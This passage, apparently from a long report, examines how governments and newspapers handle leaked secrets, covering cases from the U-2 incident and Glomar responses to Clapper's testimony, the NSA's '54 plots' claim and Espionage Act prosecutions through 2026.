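Over the next year officials told the *New York Times* that the program was critical to preventing another attack like that of 2001, and that terrorists who read about it would change how they communicated. They cited plots it had helped to stop. They also described internal safeguards and maintained that government lawyers had found the program lawful. In November 2004 Hayden and his staff made this case to Philip Taubman, the paper's Washington bureau chief, at NSA headquarters.

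Keller and Taubman held the story over the reporters' objections. Both thought publishing might lead to American deaths, and Taubman saw gaps in the reporting. Keller also distrusted some of the sources, who wanted the story published before the presidential election and threatened to take it to another paper. He told Greenway that they "wanted to hurt Bush". The sources' motives were a reason to check their facts, but did not affect whether the program was legal. Lichtblau thought the administration had misled his editors and the story already had all its important elements in 2004.

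By early 2005 Risen was on leave writing a book and Lichtblau was working on other things. Risen then included the program in a chapter of the book and told his editors. Keller conceded that this revived the discussion but attributed his change of mind to "a slow accumulation of factors". The reporters had found more evidence of a dispute inside the government over the program's legality, and the administration had less credibility on national security than a year earlier. Keller had also come to think that al-Qaeda must already assume that someone was listening. These factors probably all mattered, but the story seems unlikely to have appeared in 2005 without the book.

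On 5 December 2005 President Bush received Keller, Taubman and the publisher, Arthur Sulzberger Jr., in the Oval Office. Officials had already warned that the paper would share the blame for the next attack. Hayden cited a man who had planned to bring down the Brooklyn Bridge with blowtorches, which Sulzberger found laughable. Sulzberger says he asked to speak to a few more people about whether the program was legal and nobody called him back, but Hayden does not remember the request. Lichtblau then heard that the White House was considering an injunction like the one in the Pentagon Papers case, so the paper published the story on its website on the evening of 15 December, before the printed edition. The paper left out some details that officials thought terrorists could use.

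Sulzberger believes that publication did not make the country less safe. Hayden replies that nobody can count the calls the NSA never intercepted, and he is right that the harm can't be measured. The delay clearly hurt the newspaper in one way. In 2013 Edward Snowden took his files elsewhere, partly because of this episode. He later told an interviewer quoted by HuffPost that even the paper's best intentions "begin to quaver" when the subject is the intelligence agencies. Baquet, by then the editor of the *New York Times*, told GBH (2014) that he had become far more sceptical of official requests.

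### Publishing the story but not the countries

In November 2005 Dana Priest of the *Washington Post* revealed that the CIA was holding terrorism suspects in secret prisons abroad. The White House urged the paper not to identify the host countries, and the *Post* withheld the names of those in Eastern Europe after officials argued that naming them could disrupt cooperation against terrorism and invite retaliation.

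Under this compromise, Americans learned the central fact, that their government was running secret prisons, and could debate it at once. The compromise was worse for Poles and Romanians, who could not ask whether their own leaders had agreed to host a prison until Human Rights Watch named both countries within a week.

The *New York Times* had faced a similar choice in late 2002, when Risen learned of a CIA prison in Thailand. Bush administration officials persuaded the paper to drop the story, but Risen reported the information a year later. The wider program stayed secret, but the CIA decided to close the prison partly because the newspaper knew where it was, according to a Senate report that Risen quotes.

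### Britain's notices and the *Guardian*'s computers

Britain has a permanent system for such negotiations. The Defence and Security Media Advisory (DSMA) Committee brings together senior officials and representatives of newspapers, broadcasters and publishers. Its five standing notices ask editors to seek advice before publishing information about military operations and plans; weapons systems; special forces and intelligence work; sensitive sites; and the identities of people in sensitive posts. An editor unsure whether a story is safe to publish can call the committee's secretary, usually a retired senior officer, at any hour. The secretary consults the relevant department and may suggest removing a name or a location.

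The British system dates from 1912, and people still call its advice "D-notices". The notices have no legal force, so an editor may ignore them, but one who follows them can still face prosecution under the Official Secrets Act. After the Bay of Pigs, Kennedy urged American publishers to accept voluntary restrictions that Aldrich compares to the British system, but they did not take up the idea.

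Editors can hold officials to a published list of sensitive subjects, and the secretary is supposed to advise on security, not embarrassment. The arrangement still depends on trust, because an editor who asks for advice reveals that a story is coming. The *Guardian* did not consult the secretary before publishing its first articles from the Snowden files in June 2013. Its editor, Alan Rusbridger, feared an injunction. The secretary wrote to news organisations that month to remind them of the notices, and the paper later sought advice.

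British officials demanded that the *Guardian* return or destroy its copy of the files, and warned that the government might otherwise go to court. The paper's editor, Alan Rusbridger, told them that other copies existed abroad. On 20 July 2013, his staff used drills and angle grinders to destroy the computers in the paper's basement while two technicians from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, watched. Rusbridger preferred this to a court case that might have stopped the reporting, which continued from New York. The destruction removed one possible target for foreign spies in London but did not suppress any of the documents.

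The episode also damaged trust in Washington. A White House spokesman had said it was hard to imagine American officials doing such a thing. A year later the Associated Press obtained emails showing that NSA leaders had known of the plan in advance. The Columbia Journalism Review took this as further evidence that reporters could not rely on the administration's claims about spying.

### What newspapers knew before the Venezuela raid

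On 3 January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. That evening Semafor, citing two unnamed people, reported in *News organizations held off on reporting Venezuela raid* (2026) that the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* had learned of the raid shortly before it began. It said both had waited several hours to publish after the administration warned of danger to the troops. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, appeared to confirm this the next day by thanking "a number of media outlets" that had received leaks and held them. Both papers at first declined to comment, according to *Trump administration thanks the media for keeping quiet before the strike* (Bauder, 2026).

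Joe Kahn, the executive editor of the *New York Times*, then denied the report as it applied to his own paper. He said the *Times* had no "verified details" of the operation to capture Maduro and no story ready, and had withheld nothing at the administration's request. TheWrap's *NY Times Didn’t Hold Maduro Capture Story at Trump Admin’s Request* adds that on 27 December the paper had reported on possible land operations by the Army's Delta Force, and that its reporters had noticed specialised aircraft arriving in the region. In mid-January the media critic Dan Kennedy (2026), in *New York Times editor says his paper did not hold back*, noted that Semafor had not corrected its story and that the *Post* had apparently not responded to it.

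The accounts are partly compatible. Semafor did not claim that the papers knew the aim was to capture Maduro, and Kahn did not deny that his reporters had heard that something was coming. They may have had a tip that they could not confirm in the few hours available. But Kahn denied that the *Times* had held a story at the government's request, which contradicts Semafor's report about the paper. He spoke on the record, while Semafor's sources were anonymous. Rubio named no outlet, and he had a reason to emphasise leaks because he was defending the decision not to tell Congress in advance. Some news organisation probably held something for a few hours, but the public evidence does not establish that the *Times* did.

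### The unspoken bargain

McCraw and Gikow (2013), in *The End to an Unspoken Bargain*, argue that talks between editors and officials were part of a wider understanding that lasted from the Pentagon Papers until the Obama administration. American law gave officials broad power to keep secrets and newspapers broad freedom to print the ones they obtained. This could have led to constant conflict, but both sides held back. Officials did not seek injunctions or prosecute publishers, and they seldom prosecuted leakers or fought to identify sources. Newspapers consulted officials and withheld what seemed truly dangerous.

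Governments and newspapers both had selfish reasons to cooperate. Officials leaked secrets themselves to promote their policies, so a strict crackdown would have been awkward, and public fights with the press hurt the government. Newspapers that published recklessly would have invited tighter laws.

McCraw was a lawyer for the *New York Times* when he wrote this, and the thesis fits large newspapers best. The injunction against *The Progressive* came during the supposed truce. The claim that published secrets did no real harm is also hard to test, for the reason Hayden gave. But the thesis explains why officials who were furious about the prison and wiretapping stories never took either newspaper to court.

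McCraw and Gikow saw three threats to the bargain between the press and the government: growing classification, more prosecutions of leakers, and publishers such as WikiLeaks that did not accept its terms. In 2010 the bargain still partly worked. Before publishing stories from the leaked diplomatic cables, the *New York Times* let officials object to particular passages. It agreed to remove material that could endanger individuals, removed some that could disrupt sensitive operations, and kept most of what was only embarrassing. But in September 2011 WikiLeaks posted the entire archive without redactions. Officials also had no editor to call before the Discord leak. They could negotiate with journalists over Snowden's documents because he wanted journalists to choose what to publish. He avoided the *Times*, though, which had listened to officials longest.

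Pressure on reporters also weakens the bargain. Risen thinks officials once avoided serious leak investigations partly because an investigation might have ended the quiet talks. He dates the change to the Valerie Plame inquiry, which began in 2003. A prosecutor investigating who had exposed Plame, a CIA officer, forced several reporters to testify. McCraw and Gikow treat that case as an exception and date the change to the Obama administration, whose Justice Department used subpoenas to pursue Risen's own sources. Either way, a reporter who calls an agency for comment now has more reason to worry that the call will help investigators find the source.

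Reporters still call officials before publishing, and editors seem most willing to agree when asked to wait a few hours for the safety of troops. In March 2025 officials accidentally included the editor of *The Atlantic* in a group chat about strikes on Yemen, and he published nothing until the forces were out of danger. It is harder to tell how often editors still agree to hold a story about a whole program for a year, because outsiders usually learn of a hold only after it has ended.

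## Denial, non-confirmation and competing accounts

Officials can respond to a published secret in several ways. They can flatly deny it, which means asserting something false. They can issue a narrowly true denial, which is accurate but leaves most listeners with a false belief. They can refuse to confirm or deny the story, which commits them to nothing. Or they can concede the basic facts and offer a competing account, claiming that the program has saved lives, that the leak has done grave damage, or that the leaker is a liar.

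Refusing to answer appeals to governments largely because nobody can disprove a refusal. A flat denial fails when someone produces the evidence, and a competing account is likely to be discredited once someone with access to the secret files checks it.

### The U-2 cover story

The standard example of a flat denial began with a military incident rather than a leak. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2, a high-altitude CIA spy plane, deep inside the Soviet Union. The Americans had a cover story ready. According to NASA's *U-2*, the space agency issued a press release saying that a weather-research flight might have strayed after its pilot reported trouble with his oxygen equipment. The National Park Service's *U-2 Incident* recounts that officials also put a U-2 in NASA colours on display.

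Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, announced that his forces had shot down a plane but did not mention the pilot. He let the Americans embellish their cover story. On 7 May he revealed that the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was alive, and that the wreckage contained a camera and film of Soviet military sites. President Eisenhower soon had to admit the truth. *The U-2 Spy Plane Incident* (2015), from ADST, an American diplomatic history association, blames the affair for ruining that month's Paris summit between the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France.

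In Deseret News' *Russia leader Nikita Khrushchev reveals the U-2 incident*, Khrushchev's biographer William Taubman says Washington made a bad situation worse by starting with "a clumsy lie" and then letting the truth out in pieces. Eisenhower used a cover story because he assumed that Powers was dead and that the story would let Khrushchev keep ignoring the flights. The Soviets had been unable to stop earlier flights and had said little about them in public, so the pretence had suited both governments.

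It is hard to separate the harm done by the lie from the harm done by the U-2 flight. Khrushchev had at first blamed militarists in Washington rather than Eisenhower, and the president could no longer use that excuse once he took responsibility, so telling the truth had a disadvantage too. But if the government had stayed silent, Americans would not have learned from the Soviet leader that it had lied to them.

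### Neither confirm nor deny

In 1975 the journalist Harriet Ann Phillippi read that the CIA had pressed editors not to report on its salvage ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, and she requested the agency's records of those contacts under the Freedom of Information Act. In the first Glomar response, the CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny having such records, but that any that existed would be classified.

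Agencies have a sound reason for refusing to confirm or deny that records exist. If an agency answered "no records" whenever it had none and refused to answer only when it had some, every refusal would confirm that records existed. To protect the secret, the agency has to refuse in both cases.

In *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed a trial judge who had ruled for the CIA after reading two secret affidavits. The appeals court held that the agency first had to explain in public, in as much detail as possible, why it could not say whether it had the records, and that Phillippi had to have a chance to challenge the explanation. The judge could consider secret evidence only after that. Lawyers cite the case as the origin of the doctrine that an agency may refuse to say whether records exist, although the court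 did not approve the CIA's refusal. It did not have to decide whether such refusals were ever allowed, because Phillippi conceded that they sometimes were.

By then the government had admitted in a Los Angeles tax case that it owned the ship. In May 1977 the Carter administration gave up the refusal altogether and acknowledged the CIA's role, according to the D.C. Circuit's later ruling in the same dispute, *Phillippi v. CIA*.

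The Glomar response has since become routine. *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide from OGIS, the office that mediates disputes over records requests, explains that courts usually accept it if the agency gives a logical or plausible explanation of how confirming that the records exist would cause harm. The CIA lists ten subjects on which it will always give this answer, including its spending and covert relationships. Agencies also use it to protect privacy, for instance when someone requests the investigative file on a person not publicly linked to a crime.

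### Facts that everyone knows and no official has acknowledged

A leak does not force an agency to drop a Glomar response. A requester must show that the agency itself has already made an official, documented disclosure of virtually the same information. Press reports do not count, nor do remarks by officials who lack authority to speak for the agency. According to OGIS, one agency's admission generally does not bind another. The rule applied when the privacy group EPIC asked the NSA about its reported partnership with Google. EPIC concedes in *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013) that the judges did not treat widespread news coverage as an acknowledgment.

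The CIA lost a similar case because senior officials had spoken publicly about drone strikes. In 2010 the American Civil Liberties Union asked for records on the use of drones to kill suspected terrorists, and the CIA would not say whether it had any. Yet President Obama had discussed drone strikes in an online forum, his counterterrorism adviser had given a speech about them, and the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, had called them "the only game in town" against al-Qaeda's leaders. In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2013), the D.C. Circuit refused to endorse "a fiction of deniability that no reasonable person would regard as plausible".

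A requester who defeats a Glomar response establishes only that the records exist, and the agency can still withhold them. After the ACLU won, the CIA admitted to having 12 legal memoranda and thousands of other relevant documents, but Courthouse News reports that a trial judge let it withhold almost all of them.

The state secrets privilege applies the same reasoning to lawsuits by letting the government keep evidence out of court, and sometimes end a case entirely, when disclosure would endanger national security. Under *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the head of the responsible department must personally consider the matter and claim the privilege in writing. A judge then decides, often without looking at the evidence, whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosing it would expose national-security secrets.

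In 2022 the Supreme Court applied the state secrets privilege to information that newspapers had reported for years. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted two former CIA contractors to testify for a Polish criminal investigation into his alleged torture at a secret CIA prison in Poland. The European Court of Human Rights had already found in 2014 that Poland hosted the prison. The Congressional Research Service's *Abu Zubaydah and the State Secrets Doctrine* (2022) explains that the Supreme Court still dismissed his request because the public reports might be wrong as long as they were not officially confirmed, and confirming them could damage relations with foreign intelligence services. The majority thought even a former contractor's testimony could amount to confirmation.

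Justice Neil Gorsuch, in dissent, thought there was no secret left to protect and suspected that the government wanted to obstruct the Polish inquiry and avoid further embarrassment. The majority had a point about diplomacy, because a foreign leader can dismiss a newspaper story more easily than an American admission. But the rule also protects officials from the consequences of their actions, and a judge who defers to them will have trouble telling whether a secrecy claim is meant to protect diplomacy or the officials themselves.

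### Clapper's answer to Senator Wyden

In 2012 Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, publicly denied that his agency had dossiers on millions of people, calling the claim "completely false". His denial was accurate if a dossier means a file compiled on a particular person, but the NSA did have the call records of nearly everyone in the United States. Senator Ron Wyden knew this from secret briefings but could not say so publicly.

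At a public hearing on 12 March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir," and, when Wyden pressed him, "Not wittingly." *James Clapper's testimony one year later* (Contorno, 2014) reports that Wyden had sent Clapper the question in advance. Wyden asked Clapper's staff afterwards to correct the record, and they declined to do so publicly.

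Edward Snowden's first leaked documents disproved James Clapper's answer to Congress in early June 2013. On 6 June, Clapper told a reporter he had meant that the NSA did not "voyeuristically pore through" Americans' emails, although his answer had not mentioned email. Two days later he told NBC that the yes-or-no question had been unfair and that he had answered in the "most truthful, or least most untruthful manner". He then wrote to the chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee to apologise for a "clearly erroneous" reply. Roll Call's *Clapper Apologizes for Erroneous Testimony to Congress* (2013) dates the letter to 21 June and its release to 2 July. In the letter, reproduced in Wakeman's *DNI James Clapper's Letter Apologizing to Congress* (2013), Clapper explained that he "simply didn't think of" the call-records program and had been thinking about the content of communications.

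Clapper's NBC interview is hard to reconcile with his letter, since he must have had the true answer in mind to pick the "least untruthful" one. He may have been confused in March and defensive in June, but confusion cannot explain why he left the public answer uncorrected for almost three months, because he also wrote that his staff had privately admitted the mistake to Wyden's staff soon after the hearing.

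Robert Turner, a national security lawyer at the University of Virginia, blamed Wyden. He told Contorno that the senator had forced Clapper either to lie or to reveal a secret, and that anyone watching would have taken a refusal to answer as a yes. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, replied that intelligence officials often save such answers for closed sessions. Wyden pointed out that Clapper had declined other questions at the same hearing. Turner was probably right that a refusal would have hinted at the answer, but it would have fitted Clapper's usual practice and left him nothing to retract. Goitein also noted that the committee's members already knew the truth, so Clapper misled the American public.

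Prosecutors never charged Clapper. Snowden later called Clapper's testimony his breaking point, but he had contacted journalists before the hearing, so the testimony can't have been his original reason for doing so.

### The 54 plots

Officials could no longer deny the program after June 2013, so they argued that it worked. On 18 June Alexander told a House committee that the NSA's programs had helped prevent "over 50 potential terrorist events". A week later he gave the exact number, 54, and said cautiously that the programs had "contributed to our understanding" and in many cases helped disrupt plots.

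ProPublica's *Claim on Attacks Thwarted by NSA Spreads Despite Lack of Evidence* (2013) traces how this caution soon disappeared. President Obama said in Berlin that the information had averted at least 50 threats. A slide at one of Alexander's own talks read "54 ATTACKS THWARTED". Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, repeated the claim in the House, and another congressman told voters that the phone records alone had stopped 54 plots inside the United States.

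The figure of 54 cases combined two programs: the bulk collection of Americans' call records under Section 215, which had caused most of the anger, and the collection of foreigners' communications under Section 702. Senator Patrick Leahy, who had read the classified list, tried to separate them. The transcript of his July hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Strengthening Privacy Rights and National Security* (2014), records John Inglis, the NSA's deputy director, conceding that the call records had not been essential in 54 cases and offering only one in which they came close. In October, according to The Washington Times (2013), Alexander went further and accepted that the call records had foiled one plot or perhaps two.

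| What officials or reviewers were counting | Cases |
|---|---|
| Events in which either program contributed | 54 |
| Actual plots, leaving out cases of "material support" for terrorism | 42 |
| Events with a link to the United States | 13 |
| Events in which the call records played any part | 12 |
| Cases that came close to depending on the call records | 1 |
| Threats to the United States where the call records changed an investigation's outcome | 0 |

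The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body whose members could read the secret files, found no case in which the call-records program had directly helped to discover or disrupt an attack. Its January 2014 report, which the digital-rights group EFF (2014) filed as evidence in a lawsuit, examined all twelve cases that involved the call records. In most of them, the records only confirmed what the FBI had learned by other means. In five, they helped show that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts, which saved investigators some effort.

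Only the case of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego man who sent $8,500 to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab, came close to supporting officials' claims that the NSA's phone-records program had stopped terrorist attacks. He was not planning an attack, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board thought the FBI might have found him without the program. In *United States v. Moalin* (2020), the Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction but found that the government had not needed the call records to justify wiretapping him. The judges added that if officials' public statements had suggested otherwise, the classified record did not support that impression.

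The officials' claims had some basis. Alexander credited Section 702 with the first tip in about half of the 54 cases, and Leahy agreed that the list showed the value of that program. The Board accepted that an intelligence tool can be useful without supplying the decisive clue. Rachel Brand, a Board member who opposed ending the call-records program, argued that past successes were too narrow a test for a tool meant to prevent rare disasters. Her argument was a better defence of the program than the 54 plots, but officials would have found it harder to present briefly.

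### Claims of grave damage

Officials can also shift attention from the program to the harm from the leak. Outsiders usually can't check such claims, so it is useful to compare the original warnings with later assessments. In the Pentagon Papers case, the government's lawyer eventually conceded that he had seen no trace of harm. Stout (2014), in *The Pentagon Papers and Premature Publication*, adds that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had told President Nixon at the time that officials could safely release 95% of the material. Nixon said he cared more about the principle that the government, not a newspaper, should decide what to release.

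After WikiLeaks published the Afghan war reports in July 2010, Admiral Mike Mullen, the top US military officer, said the organisation might already have blood on its hands. That November, Defense Secretary Robert Gates called the consequences of the leaked diplomatic cables for US foreign policy "fairly modest". At Chelsea Manning's sentencing in 2013, Robert Carr, the retired general who had led the Pentagon's review of the damage, could not name anyone whom the Taliban had killed because of the war reports. But the reports did name Afghans who had helped American forces, and officials took steps to protect some of the people at risk, so Carr's testimony does not show that the warnings were baseless.

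It is less settled how much harm Snowden's leaks did. Clapper told senators in January 2014 that Snowden had carried out the most damaging theft of intelligence in American history. That June Michael Rogers, Alexander's successor at the NSA, reported that terrorist groups had changed how they communicated, but he declined to call the damage catastrophic. Whitfield (2014), in *Are Snowden's leaks dangerous?*, found no public evidence of notable harm and recommended taking the warnings "with a pillar of salt". Stout is more cautious about comparing Snowden's leaks with the 1971 leak of the Pentagon Papers, because Ellsberg leaked a history while Snowden's files revealed how the NSA collects intelligence.

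After terrorists attacked Paris in November 2015, CIA Director John Brennan complained that "handwringing" since Snowden's leaks had made plots harder to stop. The Intercept's *U.S. Mass Surveillance Has No Record of Thwarting Large Terror Attacks* (2015) answered that the NSA's mass surveillance had not stopped such attacks before the leaks either. The Intercept was hardly neutral, since its founders had received Snowden's files. The article also missed part of Brennan's point, because a program with no major successes may still lose useful information when its targets become more careful.

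The House Intelligence Committee made the fullest official case against Snowden in September 2016, a day before a sympathetic film about him opened in American cinemas. Members of both parties endorsed a report that accused him of taking 1.5 million documents, most of them unrelated to Americans' privacy, and of doing "tremendous damage". They also called him a serial exaggerator, writing that he had never earned a high-school equivalency certificate and had left Army training because of shin splints, not the broken legs he claimed.

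Barton Gellman, one of the reporters to whom Snowden gave documents, replied that records showed Snowden had earned the certificate and that Army doctors had diagnosed stress fractures in both legs. These points are minor, but they were among the few claims an outsider could check. The committee kept most of its evidence of damage secret, even in the longer version it released that December. Its errors are a reason to read its other claims warily, but they do not disprove its complaint that many of the files concerned spying on foreign governments and armed forces, which was the NSA's job.

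Early damage estimates probably run high because officials who have to protect agents and replace compromised methods assume, as they should, that an enemy will read every file the leaker could have copied. That assumption gives the public a poor estimate of the harm that has actually occurred.

### How long a denial lasts

A denial can succeed when the secret will soon stop mattering, as with a raid that will be over by morning. It is much riskier for a program meant to run for years and known to hundreds of people. The officials who denied the U-2 flight and the call-records program also did not know what evidence the other side had. Khrushchev held back his evidence until the Americans had committed themselves to the NASA cover story, which lasted only a few days. A leaker with documents can also wait for a denial before releasing them.

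Officials refused to discuss the *Glomar Explorer* for about two years. When the Carter administration abandoned that policy, they had no false statement to explain. Clapper's answer stood for twelve weeks. Leahy raised it at the start of his July hearing, and Charles Grassley, the committee's senior Republican, told the witnesses that "nothing can excuse this kind of behavior".

The exaggerated account of the program's success also hurt its defenders, because it gave critics a number to test. In December 2013, federal judge Richard Leon ruled that the collection of call records was probably unconstitutional. He cited ProPublica's article on the 54 plots when weighing the NSA's claims about the attacks it had stopped.

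## Prosecuting leakers, and whether it deters others

A government that cannot stop or discredit a story can still punish its source. American prosecutors usually do so under the Espionage Act of 1917. They seldom used it against people who talked to the press until about 2010, but have used it regularly since. Officials defend these cases partly as a warning to everyone else with a security clearance. It is hard to tell whether the prosecutions deter leaks, because nobody knows how many there would have been without them.

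### What prosecutors must prove

No single American law forbids every disclosure of classified information. Section 793 of the Espionage Act protects information "relating to the national defense", a phrase the Act leaves undefined and the Supreme Court read broadly in 1941. To convict an insider who passed such information to a reporter, prosecutors must establish that:

- the information related to the national defence, and the government had kept it secret;
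- the defendant wilfully gave it to someone not entitled to receive it;
- if the defendant passed on knowledge rather than a document or other object, he or she had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign country.

Each count carries up to ten years in prison. Subsection (d) covers people who had the material lawfully, and subsection (e) covers people who did not. Both also punish some insiders who merely keep material they should have returned.

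Prosecutors do not have to prove that a disclosure did harm. Mulligan and Elsea explain that, under a 1988 appeals court ruling, a disclosure need only be "potentially damaging" to the United States or useful to a foreign government, and the jury decides whether it was. The document does not need a classification marking either, though a marking helps the prosecution a great deal. In 2012, the judge in the case of John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, held that jurors could largely infer from the information's classification that a trained official had reason to expect harm. This gives considerable weight to classification markings, which staff mostly copy from older documents.

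Section 798 is narrower, and violations are easier to prove. It forbids passing on, and expressly forbids publishing, classified information about codes and communications intelligence, such as the NSA's interception of calls and emails. Prosecutors must show that the defendant acted knowingly and wilfully, but not that the defendant had reason to expect harm. They charged Edward Snowden under both sections in June 2013. He has lived in Russia ever since, so no jury has heard the case.

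Neither section has an exception for disclosures that benefit the public. "Wilfully" concerns whether defendants knew the disclosure was forbidden, so judges usually treat their reasons as irrelevant to guilt and keep them from the jury. According to Mulligan and Elsea, no court or jury has acquitted a leaker on the ground that the public interest justified the disclosure. Defendants can still explain their motives at sentencing.

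The government defends this rule by arguing that several million people hold clearances and cannot each decide which secrets to keep. A trial about the value of a disclosure might also require prosecutors to reveal more secrets. But under the rule, a jury may never hear that the exposed program was illegal. A defence limited to disclosures of illegal conduct would address much of the government's first concern. Members of Congress have proposed versions of such a defence, but none has become law.

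### From Ellsberg to Assange

After losing the 1971 injunction case, the government prosecuted Daniel Ellsberg and Anthony Russo for espionage, theft and conspiracy. Russo, a former RAND colleague, had helped Ellsberg copy the Pentagon Papers. Ellsberg faced up to 115 years in prison. Their trial opened in Los Angeles in January 1973. Judge William Byrne did not allow Ellsberg to tell the jury why he had copied the study.

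The case collapsed because of government misconduct. Men working for the White House had burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist in September 1971, looking for damaging material. The FBI had overheard Ellsberg on a wiretap, and officials could not find the records. During the trial, one of President Nixon's senior aides had asked Byrne whether he would like to run the FBI. Byrne dismissed all the charges on 11 May 1973 and barred a second trial. He did not decide whether the Espionage Act applies to someone who gives secrets to a newspaper.

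A court first answered that question in the case of Samuel Morison, a naval intelligence analyst who in 1984 sent satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction to *Jane's Defence Weekly*, a British magazine. He argued that Congress had meant the law for spies. A jury convicted him in 1985, and the appeals court upheld the verdict in 1988, in the ruling that set the "potentially damaging" standard.

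Prosecutors made little use of this victory for two decades. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen 2013), a study of how the government treats leaks, counts roughly a dozen prosecutions of press sources in the Act's first 96 years, about eight of them under President Obama. Prosecutions probably rose in part because investigators could now search email, phone and computer records instead of relying on a reporter to name the source.

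As prosecutions increased, some ended in misdemeanour convictions rather than espionage convictions. Thomas Drake, an NSA official who had been in touch with a *Baltimore Sun* reporter about waste at the agency, faced five Espionage Act counts in 2010. Prosecutors dropped those counts the next year, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received probation. David Petraeus, a former CIA director who gave his biographer notebooks containing classified information, received probation and a fine for a misdemeanour.

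| Defendant | Disclosure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel Morison | Satellite photographs, to a defence magazine | 2 years; pardon in 2001 |
| Chelsea Manning | War reports and diplomatic cables, to WikiLeaks | 35 years (2013); release in 2017, after President Obama shortened the sentence |
| Jeffrey Sterling | A botched CIA operation against Iran, to James Risen | 3½ years (2015) |
| Reality Winner | One NSA report on Russian election hacking, to The Intercept | 5 years and 3 months (2018) |
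| Terry Albury | FBI documents, to The Intercept | 4 years (2018) |
| Daniel Hale | Documents on drone strikes, to The Intercept | 3 years and 9 months (2021) |
| Jack Teixeira | Intelligence on Ukraine and other countries, to an online chat group | 15 years (2024) |
| Asif Rahman | Documents on Israeli plans to strike Iran, which appeared on social media | 3 years and 1 month (2025) |

Judges seem to have punished the amount disclosed and its likely damage more than the motive. Hale told the court that he had acted out of conscience over civilians killed by drones, and he received a much shorter sentence than prosecutors wanted. Winner received a longer sentence than Hale for leaking a single document about an attack on American elections. Most of these defendants pleaded guilty, which The Dissenter's *CIA Analyst's Plea Deal Adds Further Intrigue To Espionage Act Prosecution* describes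 as the usual end of an Espionage Act case, so higher courts have had few chances to reconsider how the judges in Morison's case read the law.

Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, was a different kind of defendant because he had published secrets he had never had a duty to protect. In 2019 prosecutors charged him with 17 Espionage Act counts and a computer offence over the material Manning had supplied. He spent about five years in a British prison fighting extradition. In June 2024 he pleaded guilty in a US court on the Pacific island of Saipan to one count of conspiring to obtain and disclose defence information. The judge sentenced him to the time he had already served, and he flew home to Australia.

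The United States has still never prosecuted a traditional news organisation for publishing a leak. But Assange admitted to a crime that consisted partly of asking a source for secrets and publishing them, which national-security reporters also do. Because he pleaded guilty, no appeals court ruled on whether the First Amendment protected him. Future prosecutors can point to his conviction but can't cite it as binding precedent.

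### The cases of 2026

The Justice Department pursued at least five notable secrecy cases in 2026, three of them against contractors or former contractors accused of supplying journalists.

FBI agents arrested Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a contractor who worked as a Pentagon systems administrator, on 8 January. A grand jury indicted him two weeks later on five counts of transmitting defence information and one of retaining it, according to the Associated Press' *Pentagon contractor indicted in leak case* (2026). The FBI's *Redacted warrant affidavit* (2026) alleges that he took secrets from his workplace and passed them to a *Washington Post* reporter, and that the newspaper published at least five articles containing them. Agents also searched the reporter's home. Polantz and Cole's *Possible leaker to Washington Post told officers he ‘mishandled classified information’* reported that prosecutors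 told a court he had admitted mishandling classified information and was angry about "recent government activity". By early December, his case had not publicly reached a plea or a verdict.

Courtney Williams, an Army veteran and former defence contractor, faces four counts under section 793(d). According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, a database of incidents involving journalists, details in the court papers match Seth Harp's reporting on the Army's Delta Force. A magistrate placed her under house arrest in April pending trial, and no verdict had been publicly reported by early December.

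The CIA referred the third contractor, Ian Brinksman, to the Justice Department, and the FBI arrested him on 23 October. Investigators allege that he opened five secret reports unrelated to his work and shared information with a journalist he was dating, who published a Substack newsletter. At the end of October, Judge Anthony Trenga refused to keep him in jail before trial. Gosztola (2026) calls this outcome rare in *CIA Contractor Facing Espionage Act Charge Is Out On Bail*.

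The charges against James Comey, the former FBI director, are legally much weaker. On 5 October prosecutors filed two Espionage Act counts over a leak to the *New York Times* on 5 October 2016. Comey denies wrongdoing. His lawyers say that someone else made the alleged disclosure and that two earlier investigations, in 2017 and 2019, ended without charges, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information* (2026).

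Prosecutors charged Comey on the tenth anniversary of the alleged leak by filing an information, a charging document that needs no grand jury. Goldsmith (2026), in *DOJ’s Third Effort to Get Comey Is Another Loser*, argues that this was too late because the law requires a grand jury indictment within ten years. Comey's lawyers have asked the court to dismiss the case. Deese (2026), in *Judge grills Comey lawyers on dismissal bid*, reported that the judge questioned them sharply at a hearing in late October, and that prosecutors suggested later conduct might allow the case to continue. The judge had not publicly ruled by early December.

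On 4 December Judge Theodore Chuang sentenced John Bolton, national security adviser in President Trump's first term, to six months in prison, according to the Associated Press's *Ex-Trump national security adviser Bolton gets 6 months in prison* (2026). Bolton had sent diary-like notes containing secrets to his wife and daughter, and a hacker linked to Iran obtained some of the material from his personal email. He pleaded guilty in June to one of 18 counts and agreed to a $2.25 million fine. Prosecutors had asked for five years in prison, and Bolton had asked for probation. He must report to prison on 8 February, according to Chastain's *John Bolton to Serve Six Months in Prison for Mishandling Classified Information* (2026).

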